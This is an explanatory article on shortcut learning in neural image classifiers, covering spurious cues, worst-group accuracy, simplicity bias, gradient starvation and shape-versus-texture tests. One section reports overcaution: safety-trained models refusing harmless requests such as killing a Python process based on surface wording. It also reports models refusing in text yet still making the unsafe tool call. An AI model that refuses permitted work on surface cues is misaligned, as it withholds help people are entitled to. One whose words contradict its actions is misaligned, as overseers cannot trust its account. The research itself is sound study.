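# Shortcut learning in image classifiers, and possible shortcuts to refusal in AI agents

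## What a shortcut is and why ordinary test accuracy misses it

Shortcut learning is a machine learning model's tendency to base its answers on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in the data it learned from. Such a model does well only as long as the cue and the right answer occur together. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cow" or "pneumonia" to a picture. Most image classifiers of the past decade are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on pictures people have already labeled. The procedure uses only the pictures and their labels, with no explanation of why any label is right.

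The same phenomenon is also called "spurious correlation" or "Clever Hans behavior". Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he was relying on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see their faces.

### Cows on a beach, pneumonia in a hospital

The best-known example in image recognition is a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows with the labels that a commercial tagging service returned for each. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For a third cow, also by the water, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs are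 too few to establish that classifiers recognize cows by grass, though writers often cite them as proof.

The measurements in the same paper come from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The background is nearly constant at each location but completely different from one location to another. Beery and her coauthors trained a network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from other days at those locations and from nine new ones. It mislabeled 19.06% of the pictures from familiar locations and 41.04% of those from new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. When the pictures were cropped to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so the scenery outside the box cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera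 type also differ between locations.

A chest X-ray study from the same year, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), offers better evidence because the researchers manipulated the cue. They pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They scored their network by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

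The network scored 0.931 on the pooled set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Knowing a patient's hospital helps only when patients come from more than one, and in the pooled set it helps a great deal: a rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

Zech and colleagues tested whether networks exploit this by assembling five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When the two hospitals had equal rates, a network trained on the set scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score on new patients from those hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana scores are rough because they rest on only 39 cases of pneumonia,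 but the scores shifted in the same way for all four unbalanced sets.

The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. This network responded to the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray, but it could have identified the hospital without it, since most regions of an image were enough on their own. Retellings of this study often misattribute the token finding to the network that diagnosed pneumonia.

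### Labels, groups and two kinds of accuracy

The *label* is the answer the model should give. The *core feature* is whatever determines the label, such as the animal itself or the state of the lungs. A *shortcut*, or *spurious feature*, predicts the label in the training data without determining it. To study a suspected shortcut, researchers record its value for every picture (grass or sand, Mount Sinai or NIH) and call that value the *attribute*. Examples with the same label and attribute value form a *group*. Groups in which the shortcut agrees with the label are *majority groups*, and the rarer ones in which it disagrees are *minority groups*.

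Ordinary training goes by the name *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). It looks for the model settings θ that minimize the average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label, and ℓ a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Average accuracy has the same structure. If a group makes up a share p of the test set and the model gets a fraction a of it right, the group contributes p × a to the total, and a group with a tiny p hardly counts. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest a among the groups, whatever their size.

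Suppose that 95% of cow pictures show grass and 95% of camel pictures show sand. We can then compare a rule that uses only the background with one that uses the animal's shape and is wrong 10% of the time.

| Group | Share of ordinary test set | Share of balanced test set | Background rule, accuracy | Shape rule, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 47.5% | 25% | 100% | 90% |
| Camels on sand | 47.5% | 25% | 100% | 90% |
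| Cows on sand | 2.5% | 25% | 0% | 90% |
| Camels on grass | 2.5% | 25% | 0% | 90% |

On the ordinary test set, the background rule scores 95% and the shape rule 90%. Anyone choosing by that test would pick the background rule, and so would ERM if its loss only counted mistakes. On the balanced set, where the background no longer predicts the animal, the background rule drops to 50% and the shape rule stays at 90%. On both sets, worst-group accuracy is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the shape rule.

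Real networks show the same pattern in milder form. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network by ERM to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the attribute. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. The network's average test accuracy was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. On Waterbirds, their set of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. Accuracy on the training pictures was at least 99.9% even in the worst group, so it did not reveal the problem. A large network can fit the individual exceptions in its training set and still misclassify new ones.

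### Why a test from the same source cannot tell

Developers usually split a collection of pictures at random into a training set and a test set, which makes the two sets statistically similar, including in how often cows stand on grass. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and shape.

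At least three rules would have passed the original test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training pictures favors shape over the other two. People expect a classifier to use shape because they know what stars and moons are.

Geirhos and colleagues use this to sort the rules a network might learn by which tests they pass. An overfitting rule gives the right answers on the training set but fails on new pictures from the same source. A shortcut rule also passes on new pictures from the same source but fails once conditions change. The intended rule passes in all these settings. The usual random split detects overfitting well, but it can't separate a shortcut from the intended rule, because both pass. For example, all of the pneumonia network's scores came from X-rays it had never seen,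 and its training stopped as soon as performance on held-out images stopped improving.

A test can expose a shortcut only if it includes images where the cue doesn't match the label, and new data may not include any. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of COVID-19 detectors that many groups were publishing at the time, with all positive X-rays from one source and all negative ones from another. The minority groups in such data are empty, so nobody can compute worst-group accuracy from it. The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Some of the remaining performance may also have come from a shortcut, because the patient's position in the frame differed between positive and negative cases in both collections, and a model that relies on position would keep some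 of its score at the new hospitals. The researchers also edited the images to check individual cues. Swapping the side markers ("left" or "right") between a positive and a negative X-ray shifted the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

### When a cue counts as spurious

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task, however strong the correlation is, and says a shortcut arises when a model relies on one. For example, the water behind a bird is spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but if the task is to classify by habitat, the water is relevant and the plumage is spurious.

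Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how the data was collected, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. A more representative sample would fix only the second kind, because waterbirds would still tend to appear near water.

Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly, for correlations that are not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that such a correlation can still be useful for prediction. For example, the brightness of the night and the range of the tide both depend on the phase of the moon, so one predicts the other although neither causes it. Of the 287 machine learning papers they reviewed, only 12 defined spuriousness causally. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that a correlation would not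 hold on new data. Others were that it was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), harmful (80) or something a human would not use (53). Some papers made more than one complaint.

A cue can hold up on new data and still be useless for the model's purpose. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 when a drain was present and 0.770 when it was not. Because hospitals everywhere use drains, the cue may well hold up on new data, and it would do no harm if the model were used to count past cases in an archive. In an emergency department it would be useless, since the patients who need the diagnosis have no drain yet. Whether the drain is a shortcut therefore depends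 on what the model is for and where it will run. Any claim that a model is free of shortcuts must also specify its use and setting, because no correlation survives every conceivable change of conditions.

### Newer models

The experiments described so far date from 2018 to 2020. Later work still finds the problem, but not everywhere. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues blacked out a box around the lungs in chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. Networks trained on what was left still scored at least 0.74 for pneumonia, against 0.60 for a simple model that used only the patient's age and sex and the X-ray view. On photographs of the eye, hiding the optic disc reduced glaucoma detection to about chance, as it should. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* found only a small gap for MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and text (0.840 with drains, 0.812 without).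 That gap is uncertain, because three of the five "no drain" images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected did contain a drain.

Vision-language models, which answer free-form questions about pictures, have a similar weakness. According to *Seeing without Looking* (2026), they often still say an object is in a picture after researchers have removed it, apparently because the surrounding scene suggests it. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) ranked 18 such models by error on questions about random objects, and again by how often they reported absent objects that the scene suggested. The two rankings were nearly unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.15, where 1 would be full agreement).

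Their benchmark also puts the lesson of the cow-and-camel table into a formula. Let d be the share of questions on which the scene or some other cue points to the wrong answer. A model's expected error is then

E(d) = E(0) + d × (extra error when the cue misleads).

Each model's error is a straight line when plotted against d, and two models' lines can cross. The model with the lower error at d = 0, roughly the value for ordinary test sets, may have the higher error at d = 0.5.

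### Refusal as a classification problem

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. Developers train agents to refuse harmful tasks and carry out permitted ones. This decision can be treated as a classification, where the label is "refuse" or "proceed" and the core feature is whatever fact determines whether the task is permitted. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, defines *over-refusal* as declining a legitimate, safe action when neither policy nor the state of the environment gives the agent a reason to decline.

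This kind of training and testing uses *agent safety scenarios*, which are written or simulated tasks with tools. If the forbidden tasks in a collection also tend to share a surface trait, such as alarming wording, an agent could learn to refuse based on that trait, and testing it on new scenarios from the same collection would not reveal this. Testing it on a *matched pair* could. This is a pair of scenarios that differ only in the trait or only in the fact that determines whether the task is forbidden.

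It is a conjecture that agents do this, but chat models do something like it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives "How to kill a python process" as an example of a harmless request that safety-trained models may reject. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), training one model to refuse harmful requests raised its refusal of harmless rewrites of those requests from 3.63% to between 71% and 100%. But chat behavior is weak evidence about agents. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a test with 2,304 prompts, models refused unsafe requests in text but still made the tool call, and a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted how safe its actions were.

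## Predicting which features a network will prefer

In the cow-and-camel example, the background rule did better on the ordinary test set because the background was the more reliable cue. But networks sometimes rely on the less reliable cue. The explanation depends on a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) and its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

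### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses artificial data in which the two properties can be set independently. Every example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, s for the shortcut and c for the core feature. Each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at +μ when the label is +1 and at −μ when it is −1. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. A predictivity of 0.85 corresponds to μ ≈ 1.04, and 0.9 to μ ≈ 1.28.

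The network receives neither number directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = a·s·u + b·c·v,

where u and v are random directions of length 1, and a and b are the *amplification* of each feature. A feature with a larger amplification accounts for more of the variation in the input. The researchers also varied availability through *nesting*. They passed a feature through one or more layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it to the input, which makes it harder to recover.

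Some use of the shortcut is justified, because it carries information about the label. In this setup, with predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, the best possible classifier gives c about two and a half times the weight of s. Hermann and her coauthors compared each network with that optimal classifier. They ran both on a grid of 900 pairs of s and c and computed a reliance score for each. The score is +1 if the decisions follow the shortcut alone and −1 if they follow the core feature alone. The *shortcut bias* is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's.

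When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks favored the more amplified one. They could still favor the shortcut when its predictivity was only 0.85 and the amplification ratio a/b was 64. One network plotted in the paper had a shortcut bias of 0.53. At these values, deeper networks had a larger bias. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also increased the bias.

The bias also depended on nonlinearity. A linear network with one hidden layer was nearly unbiased, but the bias appeared when the hidden units were ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The paper's theory of very wide two-layer networks gives the same result. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their amplification, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ. In the case above, the products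 are about 66 for the shortcut and 1.28 for the core feature. The formula would put the shortcut ahead at any ratio above about 1.24. However, it gives only the direction of the bias, and its derivation assumes little variation within each class and approximates the ReLU, so it cannot predict how large the bias will be at a modest ratio.

The same thing happens in images. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on images that each contained a circle and a square. The shortcut determined the circle's color, and the core feature determined the square's. When the two colors were equally predictive, the bias toward the circle grew with its size in pixels relative to the square. With a circle four times as large as the square, the network favored the circle even when its color was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does,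 which may be one reason classifiers rely on backgrounds.

Nobody can set the amplification of a feature in a real photograph, so Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, estimated availability from the network itself. They used the *neural tangent kernel*, a table K that records, for every pair of examples, how much a small training step on one changes the output for the other. The table's eigenvectors are patterns of labels across the whole training set. In very wide networks trained on squared error, the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is training time and η the learning rate. Patterns with large eigenvalues are therefore learned first. For a labeling g, written as a list of +1s and −1s, availability is

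A(g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

which is high when g lines up with the fast patterns.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the labels that a ResNet-18 followed had higher availability than the true ones. But Lim and his coauthors identified those labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, so they explained its preference after the fact rather than predicting it. A more controlled test used handwritten digits with a square patch in the corner as the shortcut. Availability rose as the patch grew from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels.

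### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules, even when more complex ones would work as well or better. It is often useful, since simple rules tend to hold on new data from the same source. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from it, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

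The researchers built data with one simple, single-cut feature and 49 complex, five-band features, each of which determined the label perfectly. After training, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples to break its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features made no difference. One type of network ignored the complex features even when there were 249 of them. When the simple feature was absent, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

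A version with images gave the same result. Each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with zeros always beside cars and ones always beside trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit, though one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

Networks can also prefer a simple feature to a more predictive one. In another test, the simple feature gave the right answer at most 95% of the time, while every complex feature gave it 100% of the time. The networks scored about 95% on new data and about 50% once the researchers shuffled the simple feature. This preference reduced accuracy even on the ordinary test set, and an extensive search over training settings did not remove it.

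LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved how this can happen in a small network. The training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights slightly after each random batch of examples. Every input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither entry is informative alone. The third entry is the shortcut, and it matches the label in most examples. Training then goes through three phases:

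1. In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as the unit's effect on the output.
2. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the weight on the shortcut grows exponentially.
3. Once the network classifies the majority groups correctly by a wide margin, learning slows, and the weights for the core feature stay small.

After training, the network's accuracy is close to 100% on the majority groups and close to 0% on the minority groups. This happens with about as much data as the network would need to learn the core rule if there were no shortcut. The proof requires the minority groups' share of the data to shrink toward zero as the inputs get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the core rule as well. Larger networks also often learn core features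 that their outputs hardly use.

A network can use a complex feature even when a simpler one is available. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, also paired digits with photographs, but each digit appeared with two kinds of photograph, and the label depended on the photograph. The digit 1, for example, appeared only with cars and cats. When tested on new combinations, the network labeled 99.73% of the images with a 1 as a car or a cat. It labeled 99.00% of the dogs paired with a 1 as cats. It had used the digit to narrow the choice, then the photograph to separate animals from vehicles. A network may therefore ignore the complex feature completely, as in Shah's experiments, only when the simple feature nearly determines the label. Du warns that such clean hierarchies may be hard to observe outside synthetic data.

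### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature wins. Gradient starvation is a mechanism that can prevent the losing feature from catching up. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. It applies to cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers. With two classes, the loss on one example is

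log(1 + e^(−m)),

where the margin m is the label (+1 or −1) times the network's output. The example's influence on the next training step is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). Starvation then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start, outputs are near zero, so every example has an influence of 0.5.
2. The network learns the fast feature, and the margin grows on every example where that feature agrees with the label. At m = 5, an example's influence is about 0.007.
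3. The slower feature is present in the same examples, but their influence is now about 75 times weaker, so its weights hardly change.
4. The exceptions still have a strong influence, but there are few of them, and a large network can fit them one by one.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if increasing the first one's strength lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that the stronger of two coupled features starves the weaker one in a wide network that behaves almost linearly. They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on two curved clusters of points. When a straight line could not separate the clusters, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the clusters were moved slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network ignored one coordinate.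 Longer training, several common forms of regularization and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

If starvation comes from large margins, penalizing large outputs should weaken it. Pezeshki and his coauthors called this penalty *spectral decoupling* and tested it on colored digits, where the color matched the label in 80% to 90% of training pictures but only 10% of test pictures. A network trained without the penalty classified 23.7% of the test pictures correctly. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on gray digits. The penalized network still learned the color, but was less confident in it, so the digit's shape could outweigh the color. On CelebA, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%. Both results depended on tuning. For the digits, the researchers used the test conditions to choose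 the settings, which is impossible when nobody knows the shortcut in advance.

However, large margins cannot be the whole explanation. Lim and colleagues proved that in linear networks, a very strong output penalty leads to the same decision boundary as training on squared error. They also proved that this boundary still favors the shortcut when the majority groups are much larger and the examples within each group vary enough. Starvation can help when the fast feature is valid, because it keeps the network from learning weaker patterns that would not hold on new data.

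The optimizer also matters, but its effect depends on the setting. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), the shortcut was a single pixel added to pictures of digits. SGD did better than Muon, a newer optimizer, when the pixel was faint, and worse when it was bright. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that training on all the data at once favors shortcuts and that small random batches favor core features. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, SGD learns the shortcut, but with very large batches, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Neither result justifies relying on small batches to prevent shortcut learning.

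### Large models memorize the exceptions

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that larger models could do worse on minority groups, even though one might expect a larger network to have room for both features. A model is *overparameterized* when it is bigger than it needs to be to fit every training example. The researchers *reweighted* the training loss so that each group counted equally, then varied the model size.

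On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of new pictures in its worst group. The largest networks misclassified more than 60% in that group, although they made no mistakes on the training pictures and had a lower average error on new ones. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no overparameterized model had one below 42.4%. Without reweighting, both small and large models did badly on the worst group.

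In simulations, increasing model size caused this kind of harm only when the majority groups were large and the shortcut was informative enough relative to the core feature. With balanced groups, large models outperformed small ones even on the worst group.

Sagawa and her coauthors' explanation is based on how much a model has to memorize. A model that relies on the shortcut must memorize the minority examples, while one that relies on a noisy core feature must memorize the misleading examples in every group, and there may be many more of those. They formalized this with a linear classifier whose inputs are a core feature, a shortcut and many *noise features*, which are random numbers unrelated to the label. With enough noise features, each example has a nearly unique pattern, which the classifier can use to correct its prediction for that example without affecting the others.

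Many classifiers then fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches, up to scale, the one with the smallest weights:

minimize ‖w‖² subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Reweighting fails in large models because it does not change this solution. The required ‖w‖² grows with the number of minority examples for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and the noise, and with the total number of examples for one that uses only a noisy core feature and the noise. The paper proves that the worst-group error can reach at least two thirds in this setting, compared with less than a quarter for a model without noise features. The proof assumes that at most one example in 2,001 is a minority example, but the simulations showed the same pattern with one in ten.

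### The toy problem in numbers

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of this problem with specific values. The core attribute always equals the label. The shortcut attribute has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, so it matches the label in 90% of examples if both values are equally common. The inputs are noisy readings of these attributes, with a standard deviation of 0.15 before scaling. The scale is 1 for the core feature, 4 for the shortcut and 20 for each of 1,200 noise features.

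The cost of each solution, measured by ‖w‖², is easy to estimate if we ignore the small variation in the first two readings. The core feature is then +1 or −1, so reaching a score of 1 takes a weight of 1. The shortcut is +4 or −4, so it needs a weight of only 0.25. On an exception, the shortcut contributes −1, and the noise features must add 2. Each noise feature has a standard deviation of 20 × 0.15 = 3, so the noise pattern of one example has a squared length of about 1,200 × 3² = 10,800. Adding 2 to its score costs 2²/10,800, or about 0.00037. With 100 exceptions, the comparison is:

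| | Core feature only | Shortcut plus memorized exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the feature | 1 | 0.25 |
| Cost of that weight | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Cost of memorizing 100 exceptions | 0 | 0.037 |
| Total cost | 1 | about 0.10 |

Using the core feature alone requires ten times as much weight, although the feature is almost perfectly reliable, with an expected error rate of about 1 in 100 billion. The core feature is at a disadvantage here because its small scale makes it less available, whereas in Sagawa's version the disadvantage comes from noise. The smallest-weight solution can mix these strategies, so the table shows only which feature requires less weight.

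In the experiment, a classifier trained the ordinary way (ERM) relied mainly on the shortcut and memorized the minority examples. Memorizing them does not help with new exceptions, because their noise patterns are different. When Idrissi and colleagues discarded majority examples until the groups were equal, the classifier relied on the core feature instead. Reweighting also worked, but only if they stopped training early, as expected if longer training approaches the smallest-weight solution. Sagawa and colleagues had already seen the same benefit from discarding data on CelebA, where a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the pictures had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

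### What regression theory supports and limits

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyzed shortcuts without following the training process. Their model predicts a number from a core part and a spurious part of the input, such as a boat and its blue background. To measure reliance on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object and calculate how strongly the output still varies with the original label. This covariance, C, is zero if the model ignores the background.

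Linear regression without a penalty on its weights has an average C of zero, provided there is enough data for a unique solution. With a penalty of λ‖w‖², C rises as λ increases, then falls as all the outputs shrink. Under the theory's assumptions about the data, the λ that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data is in the range where C is positive and still rising. Because the background helps on ordinary test data, a developer who tunes the penalty on that data will choose a model that uses the background.

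The theory supports the availability account and adds a measure of simplicity. The upper bound on C grows with the largest eigenvalue of the background's covariance, which is large when backgrounds vary mainly along a few strong patterns. In photographs of boats and trucks, C fell when the researchers evened out those patterns and corrected for the background's overall magnitude. C therefore depends on how concentrated the variation is in a few patterns, as well as on the background's magnitude.

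It also supports the view that large models are prone to shortcuts. A nonlinear model with random hidden features and far more parameters than examples behaves like linear regression with a penalty, even if nobody adds one. With one common type of hidden unit, this built-in penalty was about 0.05, and the model learned the spurious correlation. With a nearly linear unit, the penalty was about 0.005, and C was close to zero.

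This theory qualifies two of the earlier explanations. A penalty is enough to make even a linear model use a shortcut. Shortcuts can also arise without gradient starvation, because the theory uses squared error and an exact solution, so no quickly learned feature reduces the influence of examples during training. However, the exact results for linear regression assume that the label depends linearly on the core feature, so they do not cover Shah's banded features or LaBonte and Muthukumar's two-entry rule.

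The amount of data can also change which feature wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs L bits to describe, plus D extra bits for each of N examples because its predictions are imperfect:

total cost = L + N × D.

Suppose the core rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.2 bits per example. The shortcut then gives the shorter total description below 50,000 examples, and the core rule does above that. More data can also hurt by making a complicated but unreliable cue worth learning, such as a set of watermarks that reveals where each picture came from. The networks that Marty and his coauthors trained on colored and watermarked digits followed the predicted order of features, but the theory has not yet been shown to predict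 the switching point for ordinary photographs.

### A checklist for ranking candidate shortcuts

A rule from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines predictivity and availability for a linear model with one core feature and one shortcut. The model follows the shortcut if

(shortcut strength) × (2 × agreement rate − 1) > core strength,

where the agreement rate is the share of training examples in which the shortcut matches the label. At a rate of 95%, the shortcut only has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature, and at 75% it has to be twice as strong. Strength has no agreed unit in real images, so the rule is better for ordering candidates than for deciding whether one is safe. Before training, a developer can go through these steps:

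1. List the cues that accompany each label, including traces of how the data was collected, and count the examples in every group. Put a cue at the top if its minority groups are empty, because nothing in the data counts against it.
2. Calculate each cue's agreement rate and compare it with how reliably the core feature can indicate the label, allowing for blurred pictures and wrong labels.
3. Estimate availability. Note how much of the input the cue covers and how little it varies, then train a linear classifier to predict the cue and another to predict the label. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks typically favored whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to decode linearly before training.
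4. Compare the number of exceptions with the size of the model. If the model can memorize them all, perfect training accuracy is no evidence that it uses the core feature.
5. Repeat the ranking after removing or balancing the top cue. As Lim and colleagues found, a strong shortcut can hide a weaker one from their availability measure.

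## Testing whether a classifier relies on texture or shape

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's shape and the texture of its fur, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one a classifier used. To find out, researchers can build images in which the two cues disagree, or remove one cue at a time. These methods have led to opposite conclusions about *convolutional neural networks* (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters and combine the results over many layers.

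### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, studied networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They first tried removing texture by turning objects into silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but this was hard to interpret because they had never seen such drawings in training. The researchers therefore made pictures that kept more of the look of a photograph but combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The procedure had four steps:

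1. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For man-made objects, the "texture" was often a crowd of them, such as many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks recognized.
2. They merged the pictures by *style transfer*, which adjusts an image until a network's responses to it match the layout of one picture and the local statistics of another. Five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of categories made 1,280. In 80 of these, shape and texture came from the same category, so the analysis left them out.
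3. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions favored neither cue. For the networks, the researchers translated the 1,000 ImageNet categories into the same 16.
4. They counted the answers that matched the shape or the texture, ignored all others, and calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Here is the calculation for three imaginary networks on the 1,200 conflict images:

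| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 540 | 480 | 180/720 = 25% |
| B | 30 | 90 | 1,080 | 30/120 = 25% |
| C | 180 | 180 | 840 | 180/360 = 50% |

Classifiers A and B have the same shape bias, although A recognizes six times as many shapes. C recognizes no more shapes than A, but its shape bias is twice as high because it recognizes fewer textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticize the measure for both reasons in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*.

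People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer CNN, did so in 22.1%, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when Geirhos and colleagues asked them to ignore the shape and pick the texture. A network trained on Open Images, a different photo collection, had a texture bias similar to that of its ImageNet counterpart.

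### Training on stylized pictures

Geirhos and his coauthors suspected that the training data was responsible, because small patches are enough to do well on ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9×9 pixels had the right category among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. To prevent this, the researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The resulting collection, *Stylized-ImageNet*, keeps the overall shapes, but the textures no longer indicate the category. When both networks were trained and tested on it, the patch network reached only 10.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

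Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The costs and benefits depended on how the researchers mixed the two collections:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet | Object detection score | Error on damaged pictures (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
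| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The last column averages 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow and compression. The network with the 81% shape bias, trained only on stylized pictures, lost 16 points of ordinary accuracy and gained nothing in the other two columns. It handled noise better than the ordinary network but was worse on most kinds of blur. In a separate set of distortion tests, it did better on almost everything except blur. The improvements in the table came from training on both collections, so they are weak evidence that a higher shape bias makes a network robust. More varied training pictures could have the same effect.

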